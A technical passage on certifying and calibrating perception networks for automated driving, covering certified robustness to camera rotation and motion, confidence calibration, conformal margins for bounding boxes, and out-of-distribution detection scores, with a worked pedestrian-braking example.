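Fischer and colleagues repair the proof by bounding the interpolation error. They compare the image after two rotations with the image after the single combined rotation, and look for an upper bound E on the L2 length of the difference. Then they use ordinary smoothing with pixel noise to replace the network with one whose answer can't change within a distance of E, so the interpolation error can no longer affect the vote. The bound has to hold for at least 99.9% of the random angles, and they subtract 0.001 from p to allow for the rest.

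The repair takes a lot of computation because the vote for each random angle is itself decided by a second vote over noisy copies of the image. The ImageNet test used 50 angles and 2,500 noisy copies for each, or 125,000 network evaluations, which took about 100 seconds. This second vote also has to tolerate a large error. E was as high as 1.35 on ImageNet, even with the images blurred and their borders masked to reduce it. That is more than twice the radius of 0.58 in the earlier smoothing example.

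#### Three kinds of guarantee

Fischer and colleagues offer three versions, and only some of them could certify a frame on the road:

- The heuristic version ignores the interpolation error. It resisted the test with 100 angles well, scoring 85% on CIFAR-10, but it gives no certificate.
- The distributional version estimates E from sample images. One form calculates E for each test image and predicts accuracy on similar images, but can't certify a new one. Another uses a single E for the whole distribution, so it can certify a new image, on the condition that the image is among the 99% or so for which that E holds.
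- The individual version starts from the image that has already been rotated. It works out ranges for the pixels of every original that could have produced this image, and bounds the error over all of them.

The individual version suits a car best because a tilted camera never records the level view. On MNIST digits rotated by up to 10°, it classified 82% correctly and certified for 81% that the unrotated original had the same class. This took about 25 seconds per digit, and Fischer and colleagues report such results only for MNIST.

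For ImageNet, they used the largest error among ten random rotations, because finding the largest over all rotations took too much computation. Formally, the certificate therefore holds only against random rotations. That is a serious gap if an attacker chooses the angle, but less serious if luggage has tilted the camera.

### Bounding every pixel

Bound propagation avoids the composition problem because it works directly with the interpolated image. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) divide the range of angles into many small intervals. For each interval, they calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can take, including the effect of interpolation, and pass these ranges through the network. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case for every interval, the whole range is certified. The result is deterministic,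 and the car can run the network once per frame, without random copies of the image.

Their main advance was to make certification between 60 and 42,600 times faster than an earlier verifier, DeepG, by calculating the interpolation weights once for all images and processing the pixels in parallel. Certification was then fast enough to include the bounds in training, so the network learns to keep its worst-case output correct.

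The table compares the results. The figures for Fischer and colleagues are for the version with one E per dataset and include their correction of a programming error in the original publication.

| Study | Images | Rotation | Accuracy of the network, unrotated | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | MNIST | ±30° | 98% | 85% |
| Fischer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 56% | 30% |
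| Fischer and colleagues | ImageNet, reduced to 10 classes | ±30° | 78% | 50% |
| Fischer and colleagues | ImageNet | ±30° | 38% | 6% |
| Yang and colleagues | MNIST | ±30° | 99% | 94% |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 81% | 63% |
| Yang and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | ±5° | 32% | 17% |

Bound propagation certified more than smoothing on the small images and lost less accuracy. Smoothing worked on larger images and wider angles, but its guarantees were weaker. The studies trained different networks, which may also explain some of the differences in results.

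#### A steering network

Yang and colleagues also certified a network that predicts the steering angle from a road image. They certified it for image rotations of ±2°, apparently the first time a driving task had been certified for realistic geometric changes. The images were 66 by 200 pixels and came from a Udacity dataset.

With ordinary training, the average error was 6.07° on unrotated images, but the certified worst case was 97.56°, and the certified range of answers covered all 180° of possible steering. Including the bounds in training gave an average error of 5.36° and a certified worst case of 8.05°. Ordinary training with dropout gave the lowest average error, 4.85°, but its certificate was also useless. These bounds can't rule out a 97° steering error by an ordinarily trained network, but they don't show that one would occur.

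The result is encouraging because certified training improved both figures over ordinary training. However, rotating a finished image about its centre imitates a camera that rolls sideways, not the pitch error that changes the estimated distance to the pedestrian. Predicting one steering angle is also easier to bound than finding every person in a scene.

### Changes that do not compose

Some changes fail to compose even without interpolation. Two zoom blurs in a row are not equivalent to a single stronger one, and neither are two pixelations. Brightness shifts would compose if pixel values had no limits, but once brightening pushes a pixel to its maximum value, darkening the image can't restore the lost detail.

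*TSS* (2020), which develops separate smoothing proofs for different image changes, treats whole-pixel shifts as composable if the software fills the empty border with a reflection of the image. With a black border, they don't compose, because shifting back doesn't recover what left the frame. Neither way of filling the border reproduces what a camera records when it moves.

Hao and colleagues offer a more general method, which trains a second network to approximate the change. This network converts the image into one list of numbers and the strength of the change into another, adds the lists, and turns the sum into the altered image. Because the strength enters by addition, adding noise to both the strength and the combined list makes a smoothing proof possible again. The certified radius is divided by a factor M, which is at least 1 and grows as the approximation moves further from a change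 that composes perfectly.

The approximation also introduces an error, which Hao and colleagues bound and describe as negligible in practice. That error is measured against the software that generates the blur or snow, so it doesn't show how closely the software resembles real snow. A severity of 0.5 on the software's scale also doesn't correspond to any visibility in metres. Fog in the simple model above does compose, since densities add, but applying it requires the distance to whatever appears at each pixel, which a single photograph doesn't contain.

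### Moving the camera in three dimensions

Rotating a flat image can't imitate a camera that turns towards the pavement or moves forward. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, certify such movements for flat parts of a scene, such as road markings and traffic signs. Two views of a flat surface are related by a 3 by 3 matrix, called a homography:

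H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

K contains the focal length and image centre, R is the camera's rotation, t is its movement, and n and d give the direction and distance of the surface. The method uses H to calculate how each pixel's value changes as the camera moves, then encloses the resulting curve between straight lines. It fits the lines to sampled camera positions, so the curve might cross them between samples. A limit on how fast the curve can change determines how far it could cross, and the method shifts the lines by that amount. A verifier then checks the network for all images whose pixel values lie between the lines.

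They applied this to 100 images from each of three datasets, using networks from the verification competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. For yaw (turning sideways) of up to 5°, they certified 25% of the MNIST digits and 7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For pitch of up to 5°, they certified 5% and 10%. They certified none of the traffic signs for any of six kinds of movement, although 178 runs reached the time limit without an answer. The angles are approximate because they had to estimate a focal length for each dataset.

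A classifier that reports whether a runway is visible did little better. A verifier could prove that the classifier's answer stayed correct on 16% of images for movements of 10 centimetres and on 1% for rotations of 1°. Durand and colleagues had trained the classifier without any robustness objective. The steering task shows that training can greatly improve what a verifier can prove, so these figures may reflect ordinary training more than what is achievable.

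The method assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the surface as the camera moves. For a pure rotation, t is zero and the surface terms disappear from the formula, so the scene doesn't have to be flat. In principle, engineers could use the method to certify the 0.5° pitch error for a whole street with a pedestrian in it, except for the strip that enters the image at the border.

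#### Using a scan of the scene

For other movements, researchers have used point clouds, which are dense three-dimensional scans from which software can calculate the view from any camera position. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* applies random noise to the camera's position. On data from MetaRoom, a scanned indoor room, it certifies 81.7% accuracy for movements of up to 0.1 metres forwards or backwards. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation, reaching about 80% certified accuracy with only 30% of the calculated views.

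These guarantees are statistical, but *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* presents a deterministic method that bounds every pixel over small ranges of camera motion. The 2025 competition included a version of the task, with images of 32 by 56 pixels and networks of four or six layers plus an output layer. Kaulen and colleagues report ranges such as 0.00001 metres or 0.00025°. The pitch error in the braking example is 2,000 times that angle.

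*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) bounds the actions of camera-driven robots. It cites a method by Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff that bounds the camera's position estimated from its images. For a car, such a bound could supply the range of tilt that a certificate has to cover.

### Occlusion, new objects and combinations

When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more in the image than distant ones. With a focal length of 1000 pixels, moving the camera 0.1 metres shifts the edge of a van 10 metres away by 10 pixels and a pedestrian 15 metres away by 6.7 pixels. A strip of the pedestrian 3.3 pixels wide therefore appears from behind the van or disappears behind it. A single photograph doesn't show what was behind the van, so the new view can't be calculated from it alone. A point cloud can be used to produce the new view,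 but only for a place that someone has scanned, and it won't include anyone who arrives after the scan.

The certificates also do not cover new objects, which is a more basic limitation. Each certificate starts from a recorded image that already contains the pedestrian. Certifying a thousand images of adults on foot for 2° of tilt therefore gives no bound for a wheelchair user who appears in none of them.

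Combined changes can be certified, but over smaller ranges. Yang and colleagues certified 42% of CIFAR-10 images for simultaneous changes of 1% in scale, 1° in rotation, 1% in contrast and 0.001 in brightness. Dividing each of the six directions of camera movement into ten intervals would give a million cases per image, and including fog would add more. Fischer and colleagues note that rotations and shifts each compose approximately on their own, but combinations of the two often don't.

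In real driving, difficult conditions occur together. In the stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues, detection was worse when bad weather and obstructions coincided, and difficult conditions had a larger effect at greater distances from the sign. A tilt or fog margin measured on a pedestrian at 10 metres may therefore be too large for one at 27.7 metres, the distance at which the car has to begin detecting her.

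## Confidence scores and margins around detected objects

The margins described so far are computed from labelled recordings, and most take too long to compute while the car is moving. In every frame, a detector also produces a score for each box and the position of the box's edges, without extra computation. With enough labelled data, engineers can work out how often boxes with a given score are right and how far their edges tend to be from the real object.

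### Score margins and temperature

In the first example, the network scored an image 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "lamp post", so the score margin between the top two classes was 2. Softmax turns a score margin of M into a ratio of e^M between those two classes' values, so "pedestrian" gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as "cyclist". The network's confidence is the highest softmax value, here 0.84.

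Engineers can change the confidence by dividing all the scores by the same positive number, the temperature T, before applying softmax.

| Temperature | Scores after division | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Lamp post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

"Pedestrian" has the highest value at every temperature, so the predicted class and the distance to the decision boundary stay the same while the confidence ranges from 0.63 to 0.98.

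Many detectors score each class separately, converting a raw score s to 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the values for one box need not sum to one. Temperature can then affect which boxes the detector returns. A box with a raw score of −0.7 has a confidence of 0.33 and passes a threshold of 0.3. At a temperature of T = 0.5, its confidence falls to 0.20, and the detector discards it unless the engineer lowers the threshold.

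### Calibration

A confidence of 0.84 is sensible if about 84% of detections with that score are correct. To check, engineers group detections on labelled images by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that is correct. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented detections.

| Confidence | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
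| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a detector's confidence and its accuracy across confidence bins, weighted by the number of detections in each bin. If three bins hold 20%, 30% and 50% of the detections and have gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09. A detection usually counts as correct if its class is right and its box overlaps the real object by some minimum amount, so the ECE also depends on that minimum.

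This detector is overconfident in all three groups. Temperature scaling corrects this by choosing the temperature T at which the confidences best fit a held-out labelled set. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, found that their detector was slightly overconfident and that its ECE was lowest at T = 1.3. At that temperature, the pedestrian's 0.84 would become 0.76. The method fits only one number, so it needs little data, but it applies the same correction to every object.

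Applying one correction to all detections can leave large errors for some objects. For example, a detector might assign a confidence of 0.80 to 1,000 pedestrian detections, 900 of people nearby and 100 of people far away. If 747 of the near detections (83%) and 53 of the distant ones (53%) are correct, overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the confidence, but the confidence is 27 percentage points too high for distant pedestrians. No single temperature can fix this, because lowering the confidence for distant people would also lower it for those nearby, for whom it is already 3 points too low.

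The braking example depends on the distant group, since the detector must begin finding the pedestrian at 27.7 metres. *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a 2026 survey of detectors used outside their training conditions, notes that calibration errors under those conditions can vary by class, size and image region. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses clear-day test images from the driving dataset BDD100K in which 85% of the labelled objects are cars and 9% are people, so an ECE pooled over all of them would mostly describe cars.

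### High confidence far from the training data

Some overconfidence remains at any temperature because the network is built from ReLUs, units that switch on and off. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that classifiers built from these units almost always give high confidence on inputs far from their training data.

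Suppose we multiply every value in an input by a growing factor t. Beyond some t, the units stop switching on and off and the network behaves as one linear function, so the scores and the margins between them grow in proportion to t. If the margin between two classes is 0.2t, the confidence is 0.88 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 50. Doubling the temperature only doubles the t needed for the same confidence.

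Camera images can't go that far, because pixel values have a maximum. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence. The theorem still shows that nothing in the design of an ordinary network makes confidence fall as inputs become stranger, but it doesn't prove that a mattress in the lane will get a high score.

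Developers can change the training or the network to lower confidence on such inputs. Hein and colleagues used a method similar to adversarial training to teach classifiers to give low confidence throughout small regions around inputs far from the data. Test error stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class, which comes to dominate the original classes as the input moves away from the data. Both methods are for classifiers, so a team would still have to test them on a detector, which also places boxes.

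### Calibration in bad weather and at night

Weather and darkness, which are more ordinary changes than a scaled-up image, also affect calibration. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-day images from BDD100K and tested them, without adjustment, on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. Detection performance fell most at night, by up to 62.9%. The ECE of Faster R-CNN rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain, and that of DETR rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. The three YOLO detectors had the lowest calibration errors.

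The two datasets also differ in cameras and locations, so weather and light may not explain the whole change. The YOLO detectors' low ECE does not account for any people they missed.

Recalibration can improve confidence scores without restoring detection accuracy. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, cite an experiment with artificial fog in which recalibration nearly halved the calibration error, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate. Recalibration also requires labelled data from the new conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that temperature scaling, a recalibration method, assumes that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the images the detector will process in use.

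### A margin for each side of the box

The car estimates a pedestrian's distance from the bottom edge of the bounding box, and even a well-calibrated confidence score does not measure that distance. Conformal prediction uses the detector's errors on held-out data to calculate how much to enlarge the box, and it works with any trained detector without retraining.

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, describe a procedure that, for one side of the box, works as follows:

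1. Run the detector on labelled images that played no part in training, and pair each predicted box with a real object that it overlaps sufficiently.
2. For each of the n pairs, measure how many pixels the real edge lies outside the predicted edge. If it lies inside, the error is negative.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted failure rate. This error is the conformal margin.
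4. On new images, move the predicted edge outwards by that margin.

With 999 calibration objects and a 90% target, the position is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the margin is the 900th smallest calibration error. If the new object is exchangeable with the calibration objects, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This argument makes no assumptions about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

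The feet of the pedestrian at 27.7 metres appear 47 pixels below the horizon. If the 900th smallest error of the bottom edge is 4 pixels, the enlarged box ends 51 pixels below the horizon, which corresponds to 25.5 metres. A car that uses this distance starts braking about two metres earlier. The 4 pixels account only for the detector's errors in placing the edge, not for the 8.7-pixel shift from an uncorrected camera tilt of 0.5°.

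#### From one side to the whole box

If each side of a box has 90% coverage, coverage of the whole box can be as low as 60%, because each side can fail on a different 10% of objects. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 10% failure rate equally among the four sides, giving 2.5% each. With 999 objects, each side then uses its 975th smallest error as its margin, and the chance that any side fails is at most 4 × 2.5% = 10%.

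This makes the boxes larger than necessary when the sides tend to fail together. Andéol and colleagues therefore also take each object's largest error of the four and use the 900th smallest of these largest errors as the margin for all four sides.

#### How many objects a strict target needs

For a 99.99% target on one side, (n + 1) × 0.9999 must not exceed n, which requires at least 9,999 objects. With exactly that number, the margin is the largest error in the set, so one bad label could determine it. If the same target covers four sides together and the allowed error is split equally among them, the minimum rises to 39,999. With fewer objects than the minimum, no finite margin can provide the guarantee.

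The size of the calibration set also affects how close a single calibration comes to its target coverage. Timans and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 objects and a 90% target, actual coverage can reasonably lie between 88% and 92%. With 10,000 objects, the range narrows to about half a percentage point either side of the target. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach risk levels low enough for certified systems.

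### Coverage and box size in practice

Andéol and colleagues tested the method on railway signals, using 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines. They tried three existing detectors, two of which they also fine-tuned on railway images. Coverage ranged from 92% to 100%, against a target of 90%. The enlarged boxes averaged 1.33 to 1.96 times the original size, measured by the square root of the area ratio, so at the upper end they had nearly four times the area. Coverage was generally highest with the Bonferroni correction. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) also found coverage above the target and gives the same correction as the likely cause.

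Timans and colleagues used everyday photographs and two driving datasets, also with a 90% target. On BDD100K, a fixed margin in pixels covered 91% of detected objects overall, but almost 100% of small objects, 97% of medium ones and 77% of large ones. When they scaled the margin by how much five detectors disagreed about the box, overall coverage stayed at 91%, and coverage of small, medium and large objects became 87%, 90% and 93%. This required running four more detectors and increased the average interval from 51 to 64 pixels per side.

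An interval of 51 pixels extends about 26 pixels in each direction. In the braking example, a margin of 26 pixels on the bottom edge would reduce the estimated distance from 27.7 to 17.9 metres, so the car would often brake far too early. The 51-pixel average includes buses and trucks, so the margin for pedestrians may be smaller. Without a conformal step, though, intervals can be far too narrow. On the everyday photographs, intervals based only on disagreement among five detectors covered 21% of the boxes.

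In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) get the scaling from a single detector that they trained to estimate its own error for each side of the box. They tested it on the driving datasets KITTI, BDD100K and CODA and measured box size by overlap with the real box, where 100% is a perfect fit.

| Study and data | Guaranteed coverage of the whole box | Measured coverage | Size of the enlarged boxes |
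|---|---|---|---|
| Andéol and colleagues, railway signals | 90% | 92–100% | 1.33–1.96 times the predicted box |
| Timans and colleagues, BDD100K, fixed margin | 90% | 91% | 1.94 times |
| Timans and colleagues, BDD100K, scaled margin | 90% | 91% | 1.77 times |
| Ries and colleagues, KITTI, fixed or scaled | 60% | 75% or 71–72% | Overlap of 75% or 80% |
| Ries and colleagues, BDD100K, fixed or scaled | 60% | 74% or 71–72% | Overlap of 43% or 46–47% |
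| Ries and colleagues, CODA, fixed or scaled | 60% | 72% or 69–70% | Overlap of 45% or 51% |

The guarantee is 60% in the last three rows because Ries and colleagues allowed each of the box's four sides a 10% failure rate instead of splitting the 10% among them. Coverage would be 66% if the sides failed independently and 90% if they always failed together, so the measured 69–75% suggests some tendency to fail together. With a 5% failure rate per side, which guarantees 80% coverage, their full method covered 88% of the boxes on KITTI. Overlap fell to 59% with fixed margins and to 70% with scaled ones.

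Scaling gave tighter boxes on all three datasets but reduced coverage by one to four points. The CODA result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar roads than it might seem, because Ries and colleagues used a detector trained on BDD100K but calibrated the margin on objects from CODA itself. The test therefore doesn't show how a margin performs when engineers calibrate it in one place and use it in another.

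### Average coverage

A 90% guarantee is an average over all the objects the system encounters. If a tenth of them appear at night, coverage could be 95% by day and 45% at night and still average 90%. Timans and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data.

Engineers can, however, calibrate groups separately. In class-conditional calibration, each class has its own sorted list of errors and its own margin, so accurate boxes around cars can't make up for poor ones around pedestrians. Engineers can also group objects by distance, weather or light, but this requires much more data. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration objects per class. Applying that number to each combination of three distance bands and four kinds of weather would require 12,000 pedestrians. A 99.99% target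 for one side of the box in every group would require almost 120,000.

Choosing the right margin also requires identifying the object's class. A detector that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist would use the cyclist's margin. To address this, the two-step method of Timans and colleagues first uses held-out data to find a set of classes that contains the true one with 99% probability. It then applies the largest margin of any class in the set. If the set is "pedestrian or cyclist" and their margins are 5 and 8 pixels, the box grows by 8 pixels. In tests by Ries and colleagues on KITTI, a similar step reduced the overlap from 75% to 68% with fixed margins and from 80% to 77% with scaled ones.

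### Objects the detector never finds

These coverage figures apply only to detected objects. If a detector finds 90% of pedestrians and its enlarged boxes fully contain 90% of those, only 81% of all pedestrians are fully inside a box.

A detector can look better by detecting fewer objects. In the railway tests, a version of YOLOv5 trained on railway images needed the smallest margins, partly because it returned few boxes and those were accurate. When Andéol and colleagues changed the requirement to count missed signals as errors, the same detector needed boxes 12 to 26 times their original size. Two of the detectors without further training could not meet this requirement with any margin, because enlarging boxes cannot help when an image has none.

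Conformal risk control allows this change of requirement by replacing the yes-or-no question of coverage with any bounded measure of loss that never rises as the output becomes more cautious, such as the share of objects missed or the share of their area left uncovered. With the DiffusionDet detector, requiring 90% of the area to be covered on average, instead of 90% of boxes to be covered completely, reduced the enlargement from 3.2 to 1.6 times. The smaller boxes could be dangerous for braking. A tenth of a 61-pixel pedestrian's height is 6 pixels, and if the box omits those pixels at the feet, the estimated distance rises from 27.7 to about 32 metres.

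Taylor and colleagues apply risk control to the detection threshold instead. They measure the average share of objects missed per calibration image, R, and choose the highest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of images and α the permitted share of misses. The second term allows for a new image in which the detector misses everything. With 999 images and a limit of 20%, R can be at most 19.9%.

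One study tested a YOLOv8 detector on DAWN, a set of traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a separate threshold for each condition, the detector missed about 19% of objects in every condition and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all conditions, it missed 25% in fog. The 20% limit on missed objects is twice the miss rate in the braking example, and lowering the threshold can't recover a person for whom the detector produces no box. Separate thresholds also require the car to recognise the weather, and the study's camera-based weather estimators failed to separate fog from the other conditions.

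Taylor and colleagues also propose letting engineers choose λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. The detector should then keep a box when its probability p of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). At that threshold, the expected loss from dropping the box, λp, equals the expected loss from keeping it, 1 − p. With λ = 9, the detector keeps every box with a probability of at least 0.1. The rule depends on good calibration at low confidence, and combining it with a guaranteed miss rate is planned but not yet done.

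### When calibration data and the road differ

Exchangeability fails if the calibration data come from one kind of road and the car drives on another. It also fails if engineers count the same object in neighbouring video frames as separate objects, since 999 frames of one pedestrian give little information about the next person. For this reason, Andéol and colleagues kept at least five seconds between the frames they took from each video.

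A detection threshold calibrated on daytime images can miss too many objects at night, when the assumption behind it no longer holds. On BDD100K, Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear-day images to miss at most 20% of objects, but it missed 28% to 36% at night. Thresholds calibrated on night images brought the miss rate back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At ten frames per second, that is up to 1,170 false boxes every second. Many would lie outside the car's path or vanish in the next frame, but a braking system would need other ways to reject the rest.

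When conditions change but the calibration set contains some similar cases, engineers can instead use weighting. They give more weight to calibration objects that resemble the present situation and calculate the margin or threshold from the weighted data. Taylor and colleagues report that, on artificial data with abrupt changes, weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, below the 20% limit. However, the guarantee then includes a penalty for the remaining difference between the calibration data and the new conditions. Nobody knows how large that penalty is in practice, so the choice of weights is partly guesswork.

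Weighting also reduces the amount of useful data. If only 50 of 999 calibration pedestrians appear at night and the weights exclude the rest, a finite margin can support a target of at most 50/51, or about 98%. Meeting the 97.5% target for one side of a box would already require a margin as large as the largest of the 50 errors. Weighting cannot help with a pedestrian unlike anyone in the calibration set, because there are no similar examples to weight more heavily.

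## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The margins described so far do not protect a pedestrian unlike anyone in the calibration data, but engineers can try to detect such cases. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each new image by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It needs no labels for the images it scores on the road. The meaning of an alarm depends on which distribution the image falls outside.

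### Outside the ODD or outside what the network learned

Hodge and colleagues draw nested regions, the largest of which is the world, or everything the car could encounter. Inside it is the ODD, where developers claim the system is safe. The network learns an approximation that covers only part of the ODD, and that part has holes where training failed. In their earlier example, the Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD, the rare European sign is in the poorly covered part, and the sign the network failed to learn because of its training settings is in a hole.

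An OOD detector may well flag the rare European sign, because few training images resemble it. It is unlikely to flag the sign in the hole if the training set contains plenty of similar images. Whether it flags the Chinese sign depends on how much that sign looks like a European one, since the detector has no information about the ODD. For the same reason, if a system designed for daylight has night scenes in its training set, the detector would not flag night scenes, although the car has left its ODD. A clock or a light sensor would be a better check.

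### New conditions and new kinds of object

Hodge and colleagues distinguish changes in the appearance of objects from changes in the kinds of objects present. The first kind, covariate shift, changes the distribution of images, p(x), but not the correct label for each image, p(y|x). For example, someone walking at night is still a pedestrian, even if every training image shows daylight. Covariate shift can occur when rain is heavier than the designers expected, a camera mount starts to vibrate, or an owner takes a car built for American roads to Britain.

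In a semantic shift, the labels change. A new class may appear, as electric scooters did, or the definition of an existing class may change. Suppose a city reclassifies scooter riders from pedestrians to vehicles. The images look the same, so no score computed from images can detect the change. Developers have to learn of it some other way and relabel their data.

Hodge and colleagues point out that a blurred version of a known sign and a sign that nobody has seen before may need different handling. Ideally, an out-of-distribution detector would ignore harmless changes in light and react to new objects, but making it sensitive to subtle new objects also tends to make it react to noise and small changes in conditions.

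### Four scores and the shapes they assume

Most scores are computed from the network's features, the numbers in one of its last layers, rather than from the pixels, so each image is a point in feature space. Each score relies on assumptions about where the training images lie in that space, and someone who knows those assumptions can construct an input that the score misjudges.

#### Energy

The energy score combines the raw scores s_k of all the classes:

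E = −log Σ_k exp(s_k).

Familiar images should have low energy. The scores of 4, 2 and 1 in the pedestrian example give E = −4.17. If every score falls by 3, the softmax confidence remains 0.84 but the energy rises to −1.17, because energy reflects the overall level of the scores and softmax does not. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example in which a familiar image and an unfamiliar photograph of a house number have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

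The last layer usually computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features, so a score grows without limit as the features move in that class's direction. Energy therefore works only if familiar images lie far out in the direction of some class and unfamiliar ones lie near the middle, where no class scores highly. An image counts as familiar however far out it lies. Suppose a high-contrast advertising figure of a person produces the pedestrian's features at twice their strength. Ignoring the constants, its scores are 8, 4 and 2 and its energy is −8.02, so it appears more familiar than the real pedestrian.

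Another problem is that some classes get higher scores than others on ordinary images, whatever the image shows. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average score on familiar data before computing the energy. Suppose these averages are 6 for "car" and 1 for "cyclist". An ordinary cyclist scores 3 for "car" and 7 for "cyclist", while a strange object scores 8 and 1. Without the correction, the strange object has the lower energy (−8.0 against −7.0) and so seems more familiar. With it, the energies are −2.1 for the object and −6.0 for the cyclist, so the cyclist correctly seems more familiar.

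Developers can also train the network to give high energy to a set of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training data from those outliers. How well the network detects other unfamiliar objects then depends on how well the chosen outliers represent them.

#### Mahalanobis distance

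*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the distance from the image's features h to the nearest class average μ_c:

D = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The matrix Σ describes how widely the features spread around their class averages, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where familiar images vary a lot. For example, a deviation of 4 gives D = 4 in a feature with a standard deviation of 2, and D = 16 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1.

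This score assumes that each class forms one oval cloud around its average, and that the clouds all have the same shape and orientation. Suppose that on one feature, daytime pedestrians cluster around −5 and night-time pedestrians around +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The class average is 0, where there are no pedestrians, and the variance is 26. If the other classes have the same spread, a typical pedestrian gets D = 25/26, about 1, while an unfamiliar object at 0 gets D = 0, a perfect score.

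#### Nearest-neighbour distance

Another approach stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest neighbour among them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) first scales every feature list to length 1, which gives

r_k = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, with z = h/‖h‖.

The method can handle two separate clusters of pedestrians because it doesn't assume that a class has any particular shape. However, it relies on familiar images having at least k close neighbours. If k is 50 and the training set contains only 20 wheelchair users, the 50th-nearest neighbour of a new wheelchair user must be an image of something else, so the detector may raise an alarm even if the network recognises wheelchair users well.

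The scaling also discards the strength of the features. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (0.03, 0.04) both become (0.6, 0.8). A patch of fog that barely activates the network could therefore have the same scaled features as a clearly visible pedestrian.

#### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. The score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, ‖x − f(g(x))‖², where g compresses and f rebuilds. *ARES* (2022) states the underlying assumption that the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images should learn that surface and reconstruct anything away from it badly.

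However, the surface may extend far beyond the training data. Suppose each image has two pixels, which in training are always equal and between 0.3 and 0.6. A linear autoencoder that compresses each image to one number learns the line on which the two pixels are equal. An image of (0.4, 0.5) is close to the training data, but it is reconstructed as (0.45, 0.45) and has an error of 0.005. An image of (1, 1), completely white from the glare of low sun, is far from the training data but lies on the line, so its error is zero.

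Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, found that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from normal data. They analysed this failure in linear autoencoders and connected it to nonlinear ones through experiments on tabular data and real images. They warn that it could be dangerous in safety-critical uses.

#### What the features leave out

The first three scores depend on features that the network learned in order to tell its known classes apart. Hodge and colleagues describe a "feature gap", in which two objects differ greatly in meaning but share texture or shape. For example, a statue may get nearly the same features as a pedestrian, and then no distance measure in feature space can separate them. An independent model does not rely on the same features, but it adds computation and needs its own evidence that it works. Hodge and colleagues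 also cite a comparison of several scores that use the classifier's outputs, in which none was best across all datasets and networks.

### From whole images to pixels and objects

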